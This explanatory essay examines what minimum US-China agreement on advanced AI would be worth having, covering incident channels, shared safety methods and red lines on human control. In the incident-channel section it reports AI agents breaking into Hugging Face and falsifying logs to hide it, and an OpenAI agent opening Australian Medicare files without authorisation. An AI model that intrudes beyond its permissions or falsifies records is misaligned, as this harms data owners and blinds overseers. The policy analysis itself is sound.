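# Minimum viable international cooperation on advanced AI

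## What counts as a minimum agreement on advanced AI

A minimum agreement on advanced AI is the least demanding arrangement between states that would still be worth having. International cooperation could range from a telephone line between two capitals to a treaty that limits how capable a system anyone may build and requires inspections. The agreement would cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. Most proposals start with the United States and China because they lead that work, although both the risks and the rules would extend well beyond those two countries.

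The United States and China have discussed minimal guardrails for AI without defining them. On 19 November 2026, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump told NBC News that both leaders thought guardrails for AI, at least on a minimal basis, were positive. Asked what he meant by minimal, he said the two had not gone into definitions. The Danish newspaper B.T. carried the exchange from Reuters in *Trump* (2026). A day later, Trump announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", without saying what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had also discussed guardrails with Xi in May, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026).

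### Four tests

What counts as a minimum agreement on advanced AI depends on what the agreement has to achieve. It may be too small to help or too large for anyone to sign. A minimum agreement has to pass four tests, and most of the difficulty is in passing them all at once.

Political survival means that leaders can sign without losing power and that the agreement can outlast a change of government. These two requirements conflict. A political commitment, which is a public promise between governments without legal force, takes little more than a signature, but a successor can drop it just as easily. A treaty is harder to abandon, but in the United States it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president who backs an agreement could also turn against it quickly, since Trump's position changed greatly within one autumn. Before Xi's state visit in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave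 the matter "exactly where it is" (L.A. Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The announcement of joint guardrails came less than eight weeks later.

An agreement is institutionally practical if identifiable bodies have the authority, staff and information to run it in time to matter. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up since 2023 to test frontier systems for dangerous abilities, are the obvious candidates for the technical work. But few of them have a mandate to judge another state's conduct, which is a different job from testing a company's system at home. Vague promises do badly on this test. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that after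 Shenzhen the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, but that no written statement included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

Moral defensibility means that the signatories can justify the agreement to the people it binds, burdens or leaves out. Those people include citizens of countries that build no frontier AI but would still suffer from an accident, or from a halt that delayed a medicine by ten years.

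An agreement is sufficient if it reduces a serious risk by enough to justify its drawbacks. Its wording rarely settles whether it does. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the L.A. Times before the September summit that a hotline was the most likely outcome, and that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it. The summit did produce roughly that kind of channel, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two hotlines with identical founding documents could prevent very different things. The drawbacks also vary, and include expense, delayed benefits, and false reassurance if governments wrongly believe that a weak agreement has dealt with a danger.

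Improving an agreement on one test often makes it worse on another. Loose wording makes an agreement easy to sign but leaves officials with nothing to administer. Intrusive checks make it more likely to work, but they require a government to let its rival's inspectors near its most valuable laboratories. Including a hundred more states gives more people a say but may add years to the talks.

An arrangement can pass three tests and still fail. Suppose the United States and China agreed to bar companies outside their two countries from training AI systems above a certain compute threshold, and to deny advanced chips to anyone who broke the rule. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a system and adjusts its internal numbers until its output improves. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which training triggers monitoring or a ban. It is counted in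 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the European Union's AI Act, extra duties for developers generally begin at 10^25 FLOP.

Neither leader would face much opposition to this arrangement at home, since the burden falls on foreigners. Part of the system it needs already exists. Washington licenses chip sales to China, and on 16 November it tightened access again, including access through rented data centres overseas, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the risk is that dangerous systems spread to dozens of developers, the arrangement would plausibly reduce it a good deal. But it is not morally defensible, because the rest of the world would bear the whole restriction with no say in setting it, while the two states with the most powerful systems exempted themselves.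 A defender could reply that preventing a catastrophe also benefits the excluded countries, but that argument would be much stronger if Washington and Beijing accepted the same limit.

### Possible or likely

Political survival and institutional practicality are both matters of feasibility, a word people use in two senses. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about, then distinguish two tests. Under the binary test, an outcome is feasible only if the action that would produce it conflicts with no hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics. Under the scalar test, one outcome is more feasible than another if it is more probable given soft constraints such as economic conditions, institutions and habits of mind, which people can change with time and effort. Silva (2019)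 credits the article with helping to open a debate on a concept that political philosophers had seldom examined for its own sake.

An international cap on AI training easily passes the binary test, but so does nearly every other proposal in this field, so a government learns little from the result. The arguments are about likelihood. In the same literature, many philosophers define feasibility as the chance of success *conditional on trying*. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that both governments seriously attempt a verified cap, and a 40 per cent chance that they succeed if they do. The overall chance of success is then 4 per cent. An advocate who quotes the 40 per cent figure and a sceptic who quotes the 4 per cent figure may agree on every fact but disagree about whether to treat leaders' unwillingness as a fixed obstacle or as something to work on.

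Unwillingness of that kind is a soft constraint, so any estimate of it can become outdated. WGCU placed Trump's turn to guardrails in the context of two pressures. One was a run of technology outages in the United States, which had led to the White House cyber director losing their job. The other was the midterm elections, in which voters of both parties showed their opposition to unchecked data-centre growth. This suggests that a forecast from September about what Trump would accept was already a poor guide by late November, though it does not prove that those pressures changed his mind. Assessing an agreement's political survival therefore means estimating how likely it is to hold across the range of conditions its signatories will probably face, including a worse political mood than the one in which they signed.

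### Why states might need an agreement at all

The case for an international agreement rests on dangers that cross borders and on competitive pressure, which discourages any one state from dealing with those dangers alone. Much of AI policy needs no treaty. If a hospital buys a bad diagnostic program, for example, its own government can deal with it.

An attack launched in one country can disable computers in another, and an AI system that escapes its developers' control may spread beyond their machines. National law can restrain domestic companies but not laboratories abroad. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (May 2026) observed that the United States and China each have reason to stop the other from using AI tools against them or releasing rogue systems, but questioned whether either could trust the other to keep to shared norms.

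Competition makes this worse, because caution takes time and each side sees delay as losing ground. Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks. On that reasoning, evidence that AI is dangerous becomes a reason to build it faster. The Star also reported a commercial complaint, that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek wrongfully draw on rivals' models to make products far more cheaply and with fewer safeguards. A company that pays for safety work while a competitor skips it bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Analysts quoted after the September summit in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also described both a shared risk and a looming contest.

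### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this situation. In both, each government either restrains itself (holds back risky development until safety work catches up) or races. The invented numbers rank outcomes from worst to best. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does:

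| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by one point in either case, and China's payoffs are the same. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

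Trust does not help here, because an American president who felt certain of Chinese restraint would still do better by racing. The agreement has to change the payoffs, which requires a penalty for racing and some chance of detecting it through verification, the means by which states establish whether others are keeping an agreement. If racing is detected with probability *q* and the offender then loses *F* points, restraint is the better choice when *q* × *F* is greater than 1. A penalty of 4 points is enough if the chance of detection is one in three, since 4/3 exceeds 1, but not if it is one in five. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, a minimum agreement must contain both verification and consequences. The consequence need not be a formal sanction. When the same states meet repeatedly, the threat of returning to racing can be enough. That threat does not work if one side expects a short burst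 of racing to win it a permanent advantage, because there would be no later round in which to punish it.

In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate provided it is confident that the other will. The name comes from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag together, or go off alone after a hare:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
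| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now the best outcome for both sides, and neither gains by breaking it, but either may still race if it doubts the other's restraint. Let *p* be the probability that Washington assigns to Chinese restraint. Washington's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. With these payoffs, an agreement doesn't need penalties as long as it gives each side enough confidence in the other's restraint.

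The confidence a government needs before it restrains depends on how much it would lose by being wrong. If restraining alone while the other raced were a disaster worth −5 instead of 1, Washington would need to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that Beijing would restrain before doing so itself. The more powerful a government believes AI will make the winner, the closer a stag hunt comes to requiring the same hard evidence as a prisoner's dilemma. Friendly statements supply little of that evidence, because even a government that intends to race does better if its rival restrains (3 points against 2) and so has good reason to profess restraint. Governments build confidence through actions that would hurt them if they were racing, such as opening a facility to visitors.

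Which table fits the United States and China depends partly on what their leaders believe. The payoffs look like a prisoner's dilemma if the leaders think the first to build a much more powerful system will dominate the other, and more like a stag hunt if they think racing ends with systems nobody controls. Xi said at the White House in September that AI must stay "always under human control", and Trump said in November that superintelligence "may be too super". Both remarks fit a stag hunt, though the reservation above about cheap talk applies, while Bessent's insistence on keeping the lead fits a prisoner's dilemma. The two governments may also disagree about which game they are in, and one that sees a stag hunt will still race if it suspects the other sees a prisoner's dilemma.

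### Five positions

People give five answers to the question of what minimum agreement on advanced AI would be worth having. This section presents them in order of how much they would require of states, starting with the least.

Some argue that no agreement is worth its drawbacks, and that states do better to rely on their own laws, defences and technological lead. Trump took a similar position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. He announced guardrails with Xi that same week.

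Other proposals would have governments warn each other of dangerous incidents and share methods for making AI systems safe, without limiting what anyone builds. This might be enough to start with if countries are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. It would not reduce the incentive to race if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do.

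A third group wants a short list of red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that states agree to forbid outright. States could carry on with everything not on the list.

The fourth position is to begin with whichever states are willing and let others join later. It is the hardest to place in this order because it specifies who takes part but not what they promise. It can require a lot of members, who accept common rules that their competitors do not, and it requires nothing of states that stay out.

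The most demanding answer is a verified limit, a cap or halt on AI development under which other states can check compliance. Its supporters think that anything less leaves the main danger in place. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a domestic version, urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and said that it could not wait until 2027. An American pause would bind only American companies, whereas an international limit would also have to bind Chinese ones, with evidence of compliance that both governments would believe.

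## The case for exchanging warnings and safety methods only

Governments that refuse any limit on AI development can still exchange information about its dangers. They would warn each other of serious accidents through an incident channel, a permanent line of communication, and share methods for testing AI systems and keeping them under control.

Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks with China, described an arrangement of this kind in New York on 10 November 2026. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He still expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The aim was partly to "prevent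 a misunderstanding between our two systems". Much of the appeal of such an arrangement is that an American president can support it while still trying to win the race.

Several American specialists doubt that the United States and China would agree to much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks.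 If so, support for even this small arrangement could weaken as China closes the gap.

Some Chinese scholars make a similar case. One Tsinghua University scholar, cited in the newsletter AI Safety in China, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work on shared risks, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises and communication about incidents. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

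Their main worry is an accident that looks like an attack. CISS, the Tsinghua security studies centre where Xiao is deputy director, has warned that powers that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the same problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way. Neither government gains from retaliating over a mistake, so an honest warning helps the sender as well as the receiver. This is the best reason to think that rivals who would cheat on a limit might still use a warning channel.

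### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

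Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". The two former officials the newspaper names both served under Biden, so its account of China's reasons is second-hand.

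Other accounts put more weight on who attended and what each side wanted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. China did bring technical ministries, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* described them as supporting agencies. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing treated the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Those aims could have conflicted even if both sides had sent the same kinds of experts.

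The two governments kept trying at first. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted that China's press release pointed to a second round after Sullivan met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in August 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the channel's collapse after the change of government mainly to how Washington had staffed it.

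Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, revived the idea in the spring of 2026. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Chinese officials had found loss of control too abstract to discuss in 2024, but a system that could break into banks and government databases was easier to take seriously. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a government dialogue on AI.

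The first round took place in September, during trade consultations between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, the usual language for such meetings. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported Bessent's disclosure that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. The two leaders approved a channel within days.

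### Two versions of the September agreement

Washington and Beijing published separate accounts of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
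| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in names drew the most attention. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Since Trump uses the new term for AI in general, the two names probably cover the same systems. A lawyer could argue that an "SI incident" must involve a system more capable than an ordinary chatbot, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

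A more serious gap is that neither government defined "incident". Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in comments to AFP whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The American proposal had at least been limited to national security, but neither published text includes that limit.

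Chinese negotiators apparently meant to settle this in November. A person involved on the Chinese side described the agenda to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. According to its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two governments would first discuss how to grade AI risks and what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then work out which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side didn't report. The last item goes beyond anything Bessent described in public, because it would set a consequence for failing to report.

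It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The dialogue was scheduled separately. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, described it as upcoming. Both reports predate 27 November, so they show only that the governments had scheduled the dialogue.

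### How a warning would travel

An incident channel is the last part of a longer process, and most of that process takes place inside one country. It has five steps:

1. The developer detects that its system has done something dangerous, such as entering a network without permission.
2. The developer reports the incident to its own government.
3. Officials decide whether the incident passes the threshold for notifying another country.
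4. They send a message explaining what happened, when, which systems are affected and whether the danger continues.
5. The other government replies. It confirms receipt, asks questions and compares the message with what it can see on its own networks.

A warning gets through only if all five steps work. Suppose each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole sequence then succeeds about 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5). A perfect hotline between the two capitals would make the fourth step certain, but it would raise the overall figure only to about 41 per cent (0.8^4). Any further improvement has to come from laboratories and officials who do not use the hotline.

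Incidents are harder to detect with AI agents than with most machinery because agents may tamper with the evidence. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A developer that relies on such logs may miss an incident and so fail to report it.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expected the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes.

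The experts VOA consulted would set different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and would quickly alert both leaders to anything involving nuclear command systems. Triolo's trigger would catch problems early but could produce so many messages that officials stopped reading them carefully. Chan's would produce few messages, but some would arrive after the harm had occurred.

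### Three earlier notification agreements

Rival governments have built channels of this sort before. The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when urgent messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. They used a teletype link because written messages were less likely to be mistranslated than telephone calls. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but neither committed to sending any.

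The line proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American carrier aircraft were heading for the area only to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. The message worked as a warning because Johnson already knew what his own aircraft were doing.

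The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships were shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding, and pilots were making mock attacks on the other side's ships. The agreement set rules for manoeuvring, banned simulated attacks and required three to five days' notice of dangerous operations on the high seas. After a collision, each navy passed information to the other through naval attachés. Officers also met every year to review incidents, which let them settle complaints without involving their leaders. The agreement did not limit how many warships either country could build, which makes it similar to a warnings-only deal on AI, but it did restrict how crews behaved, which a bare incident channel would not.

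A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a government to notify others at once of an accident that could send radiation across a border at levels that matter for safety. The government can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear technology. The notice should include the accident's time, place and likely cause, and the expected spread of radiation.

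| | 1963 hotline | 1972 agreement | 1986 convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a state must send a message | Never | Before dangerous operations and after collisions | After an accident that could harm another state |
| Who communicates | Heads of government | Navies | Named contact points, or the IAEA |
| What else states accept | Keeping the line working | Rules of conduct and yearly reviews | Answering requests for more information |

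The September texts go little further than the 1963 model, while the agenda that Yuyuan Tantian described is much closer to the 1986 nuclear convention. The convention is the better model for AI accidents because it obliges states to give warning. But it depends on two conditions that AI lacks. Governments own or license nuclear plants, so they normally hear about an accident quickly. Neighbouring countries can also detect radiation, so a state that hides a large release will probably be found out. An intrusion by an AI agent can go unnoticed for months, and whoever finds it may be unable to tell where it came from.

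### The Medicare breach

A 2026 case in Australia shows how much depends on the domestic steps. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after gaining what ChinaTechNews described as unauthorised access to a government portal. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and the Australian government found out on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

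Even a perfect incident channel between Washington and Canberra would have carried no message before August, because nobody at OpenAI knew that anything had happened. That first delay lasted between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August the company found out. The failure was in detection, and neither a hotline nor a reporting law would have fixed it directly, although a law might encourage a company to look harder.

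The channel would then have failed at the second step. OpenAI had no legal duty to tell Washington, so it could decide whether and when to do so, and American officials could not pass on a warning they had not received. This delay lasted between 10 and 40 days. Under a duty to report within five days of discovery, officials would have received the information between 6 August and 5 September. Even if they had forwarded it the same day, Canberra would have gained only 5 to 35 of the 84 days.

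Existing laws might not have covered the breach. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days of discovery. But its categories mostly involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, and opening medical files causes no bodily injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its code of practice sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Those reports go to European authorities, who have no obvious duty to alert the Australian government. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents give most network operators four hours to report larger ones, but they are designed mainly for damage to a company's own networks and data, and the Medicare breach damaged those of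 another organisation.

The third step could also have failed. The breach meets Triolo's trigger of unauthorised access but probably falls short of the serious physical or economic harm Chan has in mind. A channel built to Chan's specification might have carried no warning even if OpenAI had reported the breach at once.

Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have more. Suppose that Beijing finds an American AI agent inside a Chinese hospital network and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Of 200 such cases, 100 would then be accidents and 100 attacks. Suppose also that Washington warns Beijing of 90 of the accidents and, in 30 of the attacks, falsely says the intrusion was a mistake. Beijing receives 120 messages, of which 30 are lies, so a message lowers the probability of an attack from 50 to 25 per cent. Washington stays silent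 in the other 70 attacks and 10 accidents, so silence raises the probability to 87.5 per cent.

Now suppose that American companies tell Washington about only half of the accidents, so it can warn Beijing of 45 instead of 90. Washington would then be silent after 70 attacks and 55 accidents, so its silence should raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack only to 56 per cent. But if Beijing believes that Washington hears about nearly everything, it will still read silence as strong evidence of an attack. A channel without domestic reporting could therefore make an accident look more suspicious than it would with no channel. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever one government overestimates what the other knows.

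### What rivals can safely teach each other

Unlike warnings, safety methods can be shared before anything goes wrong. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Statements of shared intent by ministers are coordination, while a joint test of a model by two governments is collaboration, which exposes each side to more risk.

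Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint research. It could make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways. It could also help the weaker party catch up, or reveal information that bears on national security. Finally, it could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in software that both sides use.

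"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that the most suitable areas may be verification and shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for tasks such as running tests or reporting results. Cooperation in these areas need not reveal how to build a stronger model, and both verification and protocols are much less useful if only one side trusts them. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way during the Cold War, and their Joint Verification Experiment helped arms control negotiations.

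Tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, examiners need questions that separate useful help from useless help, and a good set of questions is partly a guide to making the weapon. The risk of Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release would depend on what is shared. Officials could explain how many experts review a test and how long they spend trying to defeat a model's safeguards, but they would have good reason to withhold the questions.

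A government in the lead may also choose to give away a safety device. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. The United States benefited if Soviet weapons were harder to set off without orders, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without disclosing much about the weapons. Sharing a method for stopping AI agents from copying themselves to outside machines might similarly benefit the leading government, provided an engineer could describe the method without describing the model.

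The main official forum for this kind of work does not include China. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

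Its most concrete output has been joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises tested models in several languages and then AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. If close allies can get different scores from the same model, an incident channel between Washington and Beijing will need a common testing procedure before either side can interpret a warning that a system has become dangerous.

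Individual researchers already cooperate much more than their governments do. China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although American researchers do most of that work without foreign partners. A government agreement would therefore add little by arranging more academic papers, but could add more by letting official testers compare their unpublished procedures.

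Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes that the two governments' talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Merely comparing answers would still be an exchange of methods, but if each government promised to enforce a common list of requirements, it would accept an obligation that Bessent's version leaves out.

### Warnings that expose weaknesses

A warning can reveal a weakness that a rival could attack. If Washington warned Beijing that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese water company through a flaw in common software, Beijing would also learn about the flaw, and American water companies may use the same software. Repeated warnings could also show how well a government monitors its laboratories. Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

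Supporters can reply that a useful first warning needs little detail. The recipient has to know which of its systems are affected, whether the intrusion is continuing and how to stop it. The sender can describe the flaw later, once engineers have repaired it. The 1986 convention already lets a government mark the information it supplies as confidential, and Johnson's message in 1967 explained the purpose of the flights without disclosing anything important about the aircraft.

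But a message with no detail is easy to fake. A government that had launched a deliberate attack would gain by calling it an accident, so Beijing would want evidence that an attacker could not easily supply, such as records of the agent's instructions. Those records are what an American laboratory would least like to hand over. The reply is therefore strongest when the agent is already inside the other country's network, because the victim has much of the evidence and can check a short message against it. It is weakest for a near miss inside a laboratory, where a warning would reveal a failure that the rival could not have discovered alone, and the rival might respond by copying the system or speeding up its own development. A voluntary channel would probably carry few warnings about near misses, even though those might be the most valuable.

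### Safety research that raises capability

Safety research can also make AI systems more powerful. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. The technique made models less likely to give harmful answers and much better at following instructions. An American official could fairly worry that a Chinese laboratory would use a shared method mainly for the second purpose.

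The two sides can limit the risks of cooperation by choosing its subjects carefully, as Bucknall and colleagues recommend. A common format for incident reports, for example, would not make any model more capable. The two sides could also agree on a problem and work on it separately, although each would then learn less from the other. A leader that fears losing its advantage could publish only the methods it would want every competitor to use.

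That answer works less well for techniques that keep a powerful system under control. They are meant to make such a system safe enough to use, so a government that receives them may deploy a stronger model sooner. Sharing them speeds up the race if that government would otherwise have held the model back because it couldn't control it. If the government would have deployed the model anyway, sharing makes the deployment safer, which also benefits the country that shared the techniques. American officials who believe that Beijing will not slow down therefore have more reason to share control methods than officials who think it might.

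## The case for a short list of bans

A red line restricts governments more than warnings and shared safety methods do, but it applies to only one kind of action. Governments might promise, for instance, never to let a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

The best argument for this approach is that rivals can accept it without trusting each other. The Geneva talks failed partly because China suspected American motives, but six months later the two governments agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that this was "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI". Both governments would fear a nuclear arsenal under machine control, and neither falls behind in the race for better models by ruling it out. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent likewise said that keeping humans involved in major military operations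 had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported.

A promise is also easier to enforce when a government would gain little by breaking it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 4 points deterred racing only if the chance of detection was above 25 per cent. If breaking a red line gains a government only 0.1 points instead of 1, the same penalty deters it whenever that chance is above 2.5 per cent.

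Leaders can defend a red line at home more easily than a regulatory scheme. Trump opposes "globalist regulation" of AI, but a rule that people must take part in major military decisions imposes no licence or fee on companies. It would also be hard to oppose publicly, because opponents would have to argue that machines should be allowed to start wars without human involvement.

### Two understandings on human control

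Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) has the same words in English.

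The agreed wording is narrower than many descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would include the radars, satellites and communications that warn of an attack and carry orders. The leaders mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could let AI judge whether incoming missiles were real, give its president four minutes to respond, and still claim that a human had decided. Neither government defined "human control" or offered a way to check it.

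The understanding of November 2026 covers more but is less well documented. Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and his wording shifted during the interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also quotes both phrases. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so the public has to rely on Bessent for its terms. Xi's published remarks were more general, with Global Times reporting that he wanted AI always to remain under human control.

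| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi |
| Record | The same words in both governments' accounts | Bessent's description on television |
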